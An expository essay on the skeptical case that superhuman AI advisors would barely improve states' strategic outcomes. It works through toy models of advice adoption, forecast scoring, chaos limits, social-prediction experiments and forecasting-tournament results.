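# The skeptical case that strategic judgment is not limited by intelligence

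## What the claim says and what would make it true

Strategic judgment is choosing ends and means for a state when the outcome depends on other actors and nobody can check it beforehand. Presidents, cabinets and general staffs exercise it when they decide on wars, alliances, sanctions and ultimatums. Many people who think about advanced artificial intelligence expect a system that reasons far better than humans to be far better at this too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "strategizing", or making long-term plans for distant goals, among the superpowers that a superintelligent machine might acquire. Skeptics answer that strategy is limited mainly by uncertainty, opponents, domestic politics and conflicts of value, and only slightly by a lack of analytic power. If they are right, even a superhuman advisor would do little to change what states achieve.

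Suppose a leader must decide by morning whether to send commandos into a hostile country to free forty hostages, and overnight she gains an advisor far abler than anyone on her staff. It reads every intercepted message in the original language and works through a thousand variants of the plan. It might find a landing site that the planners missed, or notice that the staff's estimate of the guard force relies on one old photograph. But it would still not know whether a guard will be awake at the wrong window, or how the host government will respond to the raid, since that government may not have decided yet and would conceal its decision if it had. The defense minister may still block the plan because of the next election. And two people with identical facts can disagree about how many soldiers' lives it is right to risk for forty hostages.

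In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, the political scientist Betts (2000) defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends". Here the word also covers economic and diplomatic means, which fit the same pattern. A strategy is a bet that the means will produce the end. In a hostage rescue, the means are helicopters and commandos, and the end is to get the hostages home without a wider war. That bet can fail even if every soldier does the job perfectly. If the commandos bring out all forty hostages and the host government then seizes the embassy, the raid has succeeded as an operation but may well have failed as strategy.

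Most people in this debate use "intelligence" to mean analytic ability, the power to process information, reason and plan. There is some disagreement about what this ability consists of. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman regard the quick processing of large amounts of information as the key advantage that AI systems could have over people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead locates intelligence in drawing up the "state space", decision theory's name for the set of ways the world might be for all the chooser knows. On this account, an intelligent chooser has a realistic list of possibilities. A list that is too long leaves the chooser unsure about every option, and a list that is too short makes some options look pointless when they aren't.

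The raid shows how leaving a possibility off the list can lead to a bad decision. If the staff never considers that the guards might have moved the hostages, waiting a day for fresh photographs looks worse than going tonight in every case on the list, so the staff rules it out. If that possibility is included, waiting may be the best choice. Most skeptics have in mind an advisor that only works through the existing list faster, and such an advisor may add little. Doubts about processing power are a much weaker objection to an advisor that supplies the possibility nobody thought of.

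### From advice to outcome

Advice has to pass through several hands before it affects anything. The advisor must name the best option, the leader must adopt it, the state must carry it out, and the outcome must respond. Some invented numbers bring out the structure. The present staff names the best available option half the time. The leader adopts what the staff names in 0.4 of cases, and the ministries and armed forces carry out what she adopts properly in 0.6 of cases. The best option, properly carried out, raises the chance of success by 0.2 over whatever would have happened otherwise. If the steps are independent of one another, the staff's whole contribution to the chance of success is the product:

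0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

Suppose the more capable advisor replaces the old staff and names the best option with probability 0.8. The gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 1.4 points. If the old staff stays but the leader follows advice twice as often, adoption rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the gain is 2.4 points. Making both changes brings the contribution to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 7.7 points. That is a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the two separate gains added together. The difference comes from the leader adopting better advice in cases where she used to ignore her advisors.

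The marginal return on analytic ability is how much the outcome improves when ability rises slightly and everything else stays the same. In this example it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, so making the advice ten points more accurate raises the chance of success by about half a point. If the government listened twice as often, the gain would double. The return on a brilliant advisor therefore depends partly on the government being advised, and a low return with one government does not imply a low return with another.

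The steps also differ in how much room they have left. Here is what each would yield if someone could perfect it and leave the other three alone:

| Step | Value now | Gain from raising it to 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the best option | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Adoption by the leader | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Execution by the state | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Effect on success | 0.2 | 9.6 |

An infallible advisor would add 2.4 points, and greater ability would add nothing further. This ceiling illustrates the skeptical case. The last row shows the largest gain, but nobody can obtain it just by deciding to, because an effect of 1 would mean that the right choice turns certain failure into certain success.

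A bottleneck is the step in a process whose improvement raises the final result most, while improving the other steps does little. The word fits the product model only loosely, because there improving any step helps somewhat, whereas in a strict bottleneck only the weakest step counts. For example, if an office can draft 50 sound plans a year, the cabinet has time to take up 40, and ministries can carry out 60, the state completes 40. Raising drafting capacity to 80 doesn't change that. Raising the cabinet's capacity to 80 instead lets the state complete 50, and drafting becomes the limit. Someone who objects that advice "isn't the bottleneck" may mean that a better advisor adds nothing until the cabinet can take up more plans, or only that it adds little until then.

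A small gain may also be worthwhile. An improvement of 1.4 percentage points means between one and two more successes per hundred decisions, and if one of those successes is an avoided war, few governments would regret paying for the advisor.

The assumption that the steps are independent is the weakest part of the model, and it can fail in either direction. Better advice may be adopted more often because its reasoning is more persuasive. But Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect the opposite from the most capable advisors. They contrast an AI advisor, which can explain how a decision would improve some measure that people understand, with an AI chief executive pursuing a strategy that can't be justified briefly. A chess engine may give up its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and so on down an enormous tree of moves. A leader offered a plan like that would have to follow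 it blindly. Suppose the abler advisor names the best option with probability 0.8 but, because its reasoning is hard to understand, persuades the leader with probability only 0.25. The state then takes the best option with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as with its old staff (0.5 × 0.4).

### The part of doubt that nobody can remove

Even the advisor's own step may be impossible to do perfectly, because naming the best option usually requires a forecast. Some uncertainty about the future is reducible, meaning that more data or better reasoning would remove it. The rest is irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could remove it given what anyone can measure. The Brier score makes this distinction exact. It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so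 a lower score is better.

Suppose the raid has a true chance of success of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 0.7. If the raid works, which happens seven times in ten, the score is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If it fails, the score is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. On average that comes to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. So the whole distance between perfect knowledge of the odds and none is 0.04. For a stated probability *p* and a true chance *q*, the expected score is

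(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Skill can shrink the left-hand term to zero, but the right-hand term is a floor that depends only on the event. It is highest for a coin toss, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when the true chance is 90%. Overconfidence also worsens the expected score. A forecaster who says 90% about the 70% raid has an expected score of 0.25, the same as the one who knows nothing.

This does not settle the question for the skeptic, for two reasons. The first is that the "true chance" of success depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose that the garrison has just changed its routine in half of all raids like this one, and that the chance of success is 45% in those raids and 95% in the rest. The average is still 70%. But a forecaster who can find out about the routine has a floor of about 0.25 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, which averages 0.15, well under 0.21.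 So some of the doubt that looked irreducible can be reduced. Whether analytic ability would reduce it depends on where the clue is. If it is in unread messages already in the files, a more capable advisor will find it. If only a person watching the gate could know, the state needs better intelligence collection, and reasoning harder about the old photographs will not help.

The other complication is that a small difference in score can change a decision. Suppose the leader values a successful raid at +4, a failed one at −6, and staying home at 0. Going is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 60%. If the true chance is 70%, she stays home when her advisor says 50% but goes when her advisor says 70%, which gives her an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = +1. The second forecast improves the Brier score by only 0.04. The same improvement would not affect her decision if the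 true chance were far from 60%.

### The argument in premises

With these pieces in place, the skeptical argument runs as follows.

1. Uncertainty: much of what decides a strategic outcome is irreducibly uncertain, and more so as the horizon, the time between the decision and its outcome, grows longer.
2. Opponents: other actors hide their strength and intentions, and they change course in response to what the state does.
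3. Politics: leaders and governments leave much good advice unused, or carry it out badly, for reasons that better advice does not touch.
4. Values: many strategic disputes are about which ends matter more, and analysis cannot settle those.
5. Therefore, raising the analytic ability behind a state's strategy, with the rest unchanged, improves its outcomes only a little.

Recent work on AI in foreign policy lends some support to the premises on uncertainty, opponents and values. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) contrasts real diplomacy with the board game *Diplomacy*, on which researchers have trained AI systems. The game has a finite number of possible positions, while the situations that can arise in world politics are unbounded. In world politics, preferences are also partly private, and nobody can observe what would have happened had a government chosen otherwise. Governments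 misrepresent what they want and what they are doing, which degrades the evidence an analyst would need. They also seldom pursue one goal that a single number could capture. The paper argues that these features make it hard to test AI systems before states rely on them. A system that is hard to test may still be useful, so the conclusion remains open.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. They establish that strategy is difficult, but ability can still matter a great deal in a difficult task. No human plays chess perfectly, for example, yet ability greatly improves a player's results. To reach the conclusion, the skeptic has to show that each obstacle is large and that greater ability would not shrink it. The premise about values comes closest to showing this on its own, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about ends. The premise about opponents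 is furthest from showing it. Adaptive opponents make forecasting harder, but being outthought also does the most harm in contests against them.

How much the skeptic has to show depends on how strong the claim is. A strong version holds that superhuman analytic ability would bring no gain over a human staff, meaning the officials, analysts and planners who now advise a leader, working as a team with ordinary software. In the product model, that is true only if one of the later steps is zero or the staff is already at the ceiling. The first condition is hard to believe of any government that sometimes takes advice.

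The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor are among those who believe that forecasting has a ceiling. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly people who work in teams with simple automated tools. In the Brier formula, this would put the left-hand term near zero for the best human teams, leaving almost no room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much allowance to make for known human flaws such as poor calibration, the failure of stated probabilities to match how often things happen. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, disputes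 the prediction. A ceiling on forecasting, if there is one, would not be a ceiling on advice, because better probabilities would not have helped the staff that overlooked the option of waiting a day.

The weak version of the claim is only that greater intelligence improves strategy less than it improves science or engineering. Barak and Edelman defend something like it. They argue mainly that prediction error grows with the time horizon until the best methods do no better than simple rules of thumb, so better information processing brings diminishing returns. They also argue that an engineer can test the stability of a bridge design before anyone builds it, whereas nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. For these reasons, they think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. This view is compatible with a large gain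 in strategy, as long as the gain in engineering is larger still, and they expect AI systems to supply valuable input and analysis to the people who decide.

The leader with the hostages is choosing between a staff with an AI system and a staff without one. Both pairs of computer scientists make a different comparison. Barak and Edelman ask whether an AI system with long-term goals of its own could overpower humanity when humans have AI tools to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. If AI tools made human strategists much better, both essays could be right about their own question while the skeptical conclusion about advisors was false.

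### The same doubts before AI

None of the four premises depends on any fact about machines, and students of war were debating them well before anyone proposed an AI advisor. Betts collected ten critiques of the idea that strategy is practicable and answered each in turn. They fall into four groups:

- Prediction: strategists cannot foresee results well enough to choose among plans, because chance and chaos intervene.
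- Psychology: leaders act on motives they do not recognize, simplify what they cannot take in, and misread the signals of foreigners.
- Organizations: armies and ministries distort a plan as they carry it out, or pursue goals of their own in its place.
- Politics: democracy and the compromises it requires pull a strategy out of shape.

The groups affect different steps in the chain from advice to outcome. Trouble with prediction makes the advice worse, psychology affects both the advice and its adoption, politics mostly affects adoption, and organizations impair execution. Values have no group of their own, but Betts brings them in when he discusses Churchill's choice to fight on in 1940. An AI advisor would affect some of these groups much more than others. It might be free of a human counselor's fears and vanities, but the leader it advises would still have hers, and the army would be unchanged.

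Betts is less skeptical than the skeptics he answers. He rates the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully as "weak at best", but sets out several scenarios in which strategy can work. He included an updated version of the article in his 2012 collection *American Force*, and wrote a later chapter, *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?* (2021), on grand strategy, the overall design meant to guide a state's policies over many years. According to the review site Classics of Strategy, Lawrence Freedman's *Strategy: A History* contains much of the same skepticism, and Hal Brands, in *What Good Is Grand Strategy?*, considers grand strategy extremely difficult but essential to attempt. These writers doubt how far anyone can steer events by plan. Whether a much better planner could steer them noticeably further is a narrower question, and the answer depends first on how much of the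 uncertainty about political events is irreducible.

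## Why some outcomes cannot be foreseen at any level of ability

Part of the uncertainty about any future event comes from not knowing the present exactly. Often a small error about the present causes only a small error in the forecast. A passenger who misjudges a train's speed by one percent misjudges the length of the journey by about one percent. In a chaotic system such as the weather, however, tiny initial differences grow exponentially, so two situations nobody could tell apart may end up completely different. If world politics is also chaotic, even a superhuman advisor will face a limit on foresight that better reasoning can extend only a little.

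### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Let δ be the error in the forecaster's picture of the present, and λ the rate at which errors grow, so that after a time *t* the error has become δ*e*^(λ*t*). Let Δ be the largest error that the decision at hand can tolerate. The forecast loses its use when the error reaches Δ, and solving for that moment gives the prediction limit,

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms grow very slowly, so even a great reduction in δ makes only a modest difference to *T*.

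Suppose a leader wants to forecast how many people in a country of 50 million will support its government. Today's estimate is off by one percentage point, errors double every month (so λ is about 0.69 per month), and she can tolerate an error of up to 16 points. The error grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, so the forecast is useful for four months. Measuring support a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten months, because the error would reach 16 points after about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A millionfold improvement would give about twenty more months, but it would require an estimate accurate to half a person, since one point of this population is 500,000 people.

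A more capable advisor that only reads the existing reports better cannot achieve such improvements. Even if it got an estimate twice as good from the same files, the forecast would hold for only one more month.

The growth rate of errors matters more than precision. If errors doubled every year, the thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by ten years. Nobody appears to have measured this rate for politics, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since that would mean running the same crisis twice from nearly the same starting point and measuring how fast the two versions diverged. Rates in other systems differ enormously. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives figures for the Lyapunov time (1/λ), in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. It is typically less than a second for chaos among the neurons of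 a brain, and probably more than 100,000 years for the slow churning of rock inside the earth, if that is chaotic at all.

### Ceilings that physics sets

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023), from the same project, use chaos to argue that some abilities have a ceiling. By a superintelligence they mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Laplace proposed in 1814 that an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that even if he was right about exact knowledge, approximate knowledge gives an approximate forecast only for a limited time. Instruments have finite precision, calculations round off, and influences from outside the model add further errors. Engineers can reduce some of these errors, but thermal and quantum noise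 remain. Weather simulations do well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the historical averages for the place.

In a frictionless game of pinball, a tiny error in placing the ball soon makes its path unpredictable. Suppose the table has three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbors. Two balls that approach a bumper side by side, almost touching the same spot, strike the curved surface at slightly different angles and so leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next bumper, the distance between their paths has grown at least fivefold (twice the gap between bumpers, divided by the radius). If a player could place the ball with an error no larger than an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, the error after 12 bounces would be 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball expected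 to hit the center of the next bumper could miss it entirely. Quantum mechanics rules out aiming much better than this, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain.

No one, however intelligent, can foresee the path much beyond the twelfth bounce. Ordinary players fall short of that limit. By the same formula, a player who aims to within a tenth of a millimeter can foresee about three bounces, and one who aims a million times more precisely can foresee eight or nine more.

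Heninger and Johnson conclude that proving a system chaotic also proves that intelligence brings diminishing returns there. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they say it is an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies microscopic noise into different behavior. They think it likely that some important human behavior is unpredictable in principle. In the hostage raid, that might include whether a particular guard looks up at a particular moment. There is no such proof for societies, and Barak and Edelman say that they call real-life systems chaotic without claiming that those systems meet the formal definition.

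### Where the abler forecaster is ahead

Barak and Edelman nonetheless use the same picture to argue that the lead of sophisticated methods over a simple baseline shrinks as the horizon grows. They give weather and macroeconomic forecasting as examples. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of political forecasting, who advises forecasters to work on questions between the "clocklike" and the "cloud-like". Simple rules are good enough for clocklike questions, and nobody can answer cloud-like ones well.

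The example of the government's support shows the same pattern. Suppose the human staff can forecast that support four months ahead, and an advisor has a picture of the present a thousand times more exact and can therefore forecast it fourteen months ahead. Both forecasts are usable for decisions that play out within four months, but only the advisor's is usable for those that take between four and fourteen. Beyond that, both can only estimate how often similar governments keep their support. How much ability matters to a state therefore depends on how long its decisions take to play out. Many, such as ultimatums and rescues, do so within weeks, while alliances and arms programs may take decades to show whether they were wise.

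AI Impacts accepts that Barak and Edelman's argument has merit but proposes two changes. One is that the horizon should take account of how chaotic the system is. As in the example above, a month may be a long time in a currency crisis and almost nothing in the ageing of a population. The other concerns the baseline. Barak and Edelman's drawing suggests that reaching the best possible forecast takes less skill at long range, because the best forecast there is a simple heuristic, but finding the right heuristic and knowing how to use it can be very difficult. On this view, the marginal return on intelligence declines, but not necessarily to zero. AI Impacts concludes that the essay gives reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and a superintelligence than one might have thought, but does not show that the gap is close to nothing.

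### Songs, tweets and families

Wars cannot be rerun to see whether they would end the same way, but sociologists have done this with an artificial market. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the eight worlds were independent runs of the same market with comparable participants.

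The songs' popularity differed from world to world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who could not see any counts. The best songs rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The first experiment had scattered the songs over a grid. A second listed them in order of popularity, and this stronger signal made the outcomes both more unequal and less predictable. More knowledge of the songs or the listeners could not have removed the unpredictability, because the worlds did not differ in either. A perfect judge of quality could have helped a record company avoid the worst songs but could not have reliably picked the hit.

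Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is far stronger in real cultural markets than it was on their site, which would make real hits harder to predict. Social influence also affects several kinds of political event. Officers deciding whether to join a coup watch which way other officers are leaning, and legislators deciding whether to abandon a prime minister do the same with their colleagues.

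A decade later, a team that again included Watts looked for the same limit in a much larger dataset. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language sites. They tried to predict how often people would retweet each one, using only information available before it was posted. They fitted their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, which is 0 for a forecaster who always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Models that used only information about the link's content had an R² below 0.05. Adding information about the user, including how far that user's earlier tweets had spread, raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on a smaller set of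 tweets with complete data. The user's record alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the information combined.

Martin and colleagues take this plateau as a sign that most of the remaining variation is chance, but that inference is open to doubt. The best earlier result they cite was 0.34, so better data and models did help. Their models also described a page's content only by its topic and a few labels, which leaves out most of what a reader would notice. A more capable reader might find clues in the text that the models could not represent.

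Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of seven million accounts, let posts spread through it like an infection, and ran each case a thousand times. This let them score a forecaster who knew exactly who had posted and how infectious the post was. If all posts were equally infectious, this ideal forecaster reached an R² of 0.93. If infectiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each post. This is probably because a varied batch contains more highly infectious posts, whose results are the largest and most erratic. Errors in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness also lowered R², which in one setting fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%. No gain in ability could raise these ceilings, though they hold for a simplified network, and Martin and colleagues say that a more realistic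 one might give different numbers.

Individual lives are hard to predict too. Salganik later led the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how 160 teams of researchers predicted six outcomes for families in a long-running study, and the organizers scored the predictions on data that no team had seen. The best entries accounted for about a fifth of the variation in children's school grades and in families' material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and layoffs. They were only somewhat better than a simple model with four variables, much as one would expect from the horizon argument. The IMV paper adds that R² for eviction is hard to compare with R² for layoffs, because 6% of families in the training data had faced an eviction and 21% a layoff.

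Better reading of the available evidence may still reduce some of this unpredictability. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* makes its claim about essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958. If that claim holds up, the essays contained information that had gone unused for decades, and the uncertainty in this case was partly reducible. But Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families in depth to find out why forecasts of life outcomes fail, and they suspect that the causes they found apply broadly (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*).

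None of these studies is about states. Foreign policy has fewer actors than a social network, and institutions such as treaties and budgets keep much of it stable from year to year. But it also provides far less data, and Martin and colleagues expect the limits on prediction to be even lower where data is harder to get. The experiments show that such limits exist in social life and can be severe, but they don't measure the limit for the outcome of a blockade.

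### Planning around what nobody can foresee

The second of the ten critiques that Betts collected argues for giving up on strategy because complexity and chance break the link between what a strategist intends and what happens. Betts answers that such disorder is common in war but not total, and that simple plans survive it. A plan that depends on a long chain of causes can fail at more points. If each step works nine times in ten and the steps are independent, a ten-step plan succeeds about 35% of the time and a two-step plan 81%. The ten-step plan is then worth choosing only if its success would be worth more than twice as much.

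This reply supports the value of strategy more than the value of a more capable advisor. The skeptic can say that if the best plans are short, a competent human staff will find them without help. But a plan that is simple to state may be hard to discover. Barak and Edelman note elsewhere in their essay that checking an answer is easier than finding it, and give the example of quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover and which undergraduates now learn. If an advisor searched thousands of candidate plans and returned one that fits on a page, the leader could judge it for herself.

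Pinball shows how planning can get around chaos. Nobody can foresee a dozen bounces, yet good players score far more than bad ones. They stop the ball on the flippers and shoot it up a ramp that brings it back to the flippers, so it spends little time among the bumpers. Critics of the chaos argument conclude that an agent can do well in a system it can't predict by choosing plans whose success doesn't depend on the unpredictable part. The raid's planners may never learn whether a guard will be awake at a certain window. But they can look for a way in that works whether he is awake or not, and an abler advisor may find one that the staff missed.

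Averages can also be predictable when individual outcomes are not. Suppose a foreign ministry deals with ten fragile countries, and each has a 10% chance of collapse in any year, independently of the others. The ministry can't say which will collapse, but if it keeps relief supplies ready for two, it will have enough in about 93% of years. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They add that in some systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. If a drought raised each country's chance of collapse to 30%, the same supplies would be enough in only 38% of years, and the ministry could not have foreseen the change from its past records.

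A government can also correct course. In the example where errors double every month, a policy based on an estimate that is one point off is 16 points off after four months. If the government measures again and adjusts every month, the error never grows beyond two points, however long the policy runs. Speed and room to act can make up for a lack of foresight, because a government that can respond within a week only has to see about a week ahead. AI Impacts notes that even the weather is partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, provided that someone adjusts the inputs every day.

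Social processes become easier to predict as they unfold. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, 2014) studied how people reshared photos on Facebook and found that a cascade's growth became more predictable as more of it became visible. People can also influence a social process without foreseeing it. *Leading the Herd astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants in an online music market, inverted the songs' true popularity. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, though not for the market as a whole.

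Martin and colleagues deliberately exclude midcourse forecasts, which draw on early results. Knowing that a film had a good opening weekend helps the studio adjust its advertising, but it doesn't help the studio decide which film to make. Strategists face both kinds of decision. A government can tighten or drop sanctions as their effects appear, so it can recover from a poor forecast if it reads the early signs well. A leader who orders a helicopter raid can change very little once the helicopters have crossed the border. The limit on foresight matters most for decisions like the raid, which nobody can reverse and whose results arrive all at once.

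### Certainty and advantage

A limit on prediction affects both sides of a contest equally. The abler side cannot be sure of success, but this alone does not determine how often it wins. In a simple model, each side's result is its ability plus luck, luck follows a bell curve, and one side is abler by one unit. If luck has a standard deviation of one unit, the abler side wins about 76% of the time. If luck is three times as large, it wins about 59% of the time. As luck increases further, the figure approaches 50% but never reaches it. Unpredictability therefore reduces the abler side's advantage as well as its certainty, and in a field where luck far outweighs everything else, the skeptic's weak claim holds even though the abler side is still more likely to win.

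Repetition restores the abler side's advantage. With the larger amount of luck, that side wins a best-of-five series about 67% of the time and a best-of-101 series about 97% of the time. Poker professionals and insurance companies profit this way. A state makes thousands of small decisions a year, on visas, patrols, tariffs and the wording of communiqués, and an advisor that improved each of them slightly might make a large difference over a decade. Great wars and great ultimatums are much rarer, and a leader may face only one in her career. In that single case, an edge of 59 to 41 is well worth having, but nobody could tell from the result whether she had it.

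## How well people have predicted political events

Since the 1980s, psychologists have collected several large sets of probability forecasts of political events and scored them against what happened. The scores give some idea of how close the best human forecasters come to the limit of what can be predicted.

### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock published the first large record of political predictions in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between states. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts answered each question by spreading ten points over three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Most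 questions were about events one, three or five years ahead.

Specialists from other fields often predicted about as well as the experts. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, the experts also struggled to beat a simple rule that predicts the base rate, meaning how often an outcome normally occurs.

An expert can have real knowledge and still score worse than such a rule. Suppose 15 of 100 leaders will fall this year. A rule that gives every leader a 15% chance of falling earns a Brier score of about 0.13. An expert gives 20 leaders she considers vulnerable a 60% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance. Six of her 20 fall, twice the normal rate, so her judgment of who is vulnerable has some value. But her score is about 0.14, worse than the rule's, because she gave the vulnerable leaders a 60% chance when 30% was right. If she had given them 30% and the rest 11%, she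 would have scored about 0.12 and beaten the rule.

Popular accounts of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* often claim that experts did no better than chimps throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject this reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They say the book showed that forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of outcome, and that it had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond five years. In his review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the chimps benefited from hard questions with narrow answer options, which gave nobody credit for knowing that an economy would not grow by a million percent. Collins thinks simple extrapolation is the fairer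 baseline, but the experts still did badly against it.

### What the tournaments found

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. The teams answered questions such as "Will Silvio Berlusconi leave office before 1 January 2012?" According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organizers chose them so that a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

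*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, with 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and with or without a 45-minute course in probability. The 60 best performers of the first year, about the top 2%, became the first superforecasters and worked in five elite teams in the second year. The table gives average scores in the second year on questions open for at least a month. The project added up the squared errors on both answers to a yes-or-no question, so scores run from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

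| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Superforecasters did as well in the first week as these people did in the last, an advantage equal to about three months of news on a question of average length. The comparison is rough because forecasters chose which questions to answer, but superforecasters still led by a wide margin after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty.

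*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, held their lead two years running. If their first-year results had been mostly luck, they would have slipped back toward the average in the second year. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions a year, against 61. Because nobody was randomly assigned to be a superforecaster, the experiment cannot separate ability from effort and good teammates. It does isolate the effect of ordinary teamwork and training, and both helped.

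*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. The participants were already above average in intelligence, and the more able among them still did better. A later review by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), reports that the strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts.

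Combining forecasts improved the project's accuracy further. Its best formula averaged people's estimates, weighting each person by record and effort, and then usually pushed the result toward 0 or 100%. Suppose three analysts each put the chance of a coup at 70%, having started from 50%. If all three read the same report, the combined estimate should still be 70%. If each had independent evidence, the odds multiply, and the estimate should be about 93%. The formula used past results to estimate how far to push between these two cases. The combined forecast was on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. Atanasov (2023) reports that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts.

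Mellers and colleagues also say that these methods let intelligent amateurs forecast 30% more accurately than professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. The comparison comes from a study of the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where analysts' bets on outcomes may not represent their written work. One team asked readers to turn the prose of intelligence reports into probabilities, and found the market more accurate. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that the readers' numbers closely followed their own opinions, so the numbers may not have measured the reports at all.

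### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can go wrong by consistently leaning in one direction, missing evidence, or reacting to things unrelated to the outcome. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model that estimates how much of a group's error comes from each.

A forecaster who knows nothing about two fair coin tosses gives a 25% chance that both land heads, and her Brier score (on the usual 0 to 1 scale) averages 0.1875. If she sees the first toss, she says 0 after a tail and 50% after a head, and her score improves to 0.125. The difference is the value of her information. If she sees two tosses and believes both count, but one is irrelevant, she says 100% after two heads and 0 otherwise, and she scores 0.25. She has as much real information as before, but the noise makes her score worse than if she had known nothing. Bias does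 much less damage here. If she sees the first toss but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she scores 0.13.

In general, when a forecaster is unbiased,

expected score = score from the base rate − information + noise.

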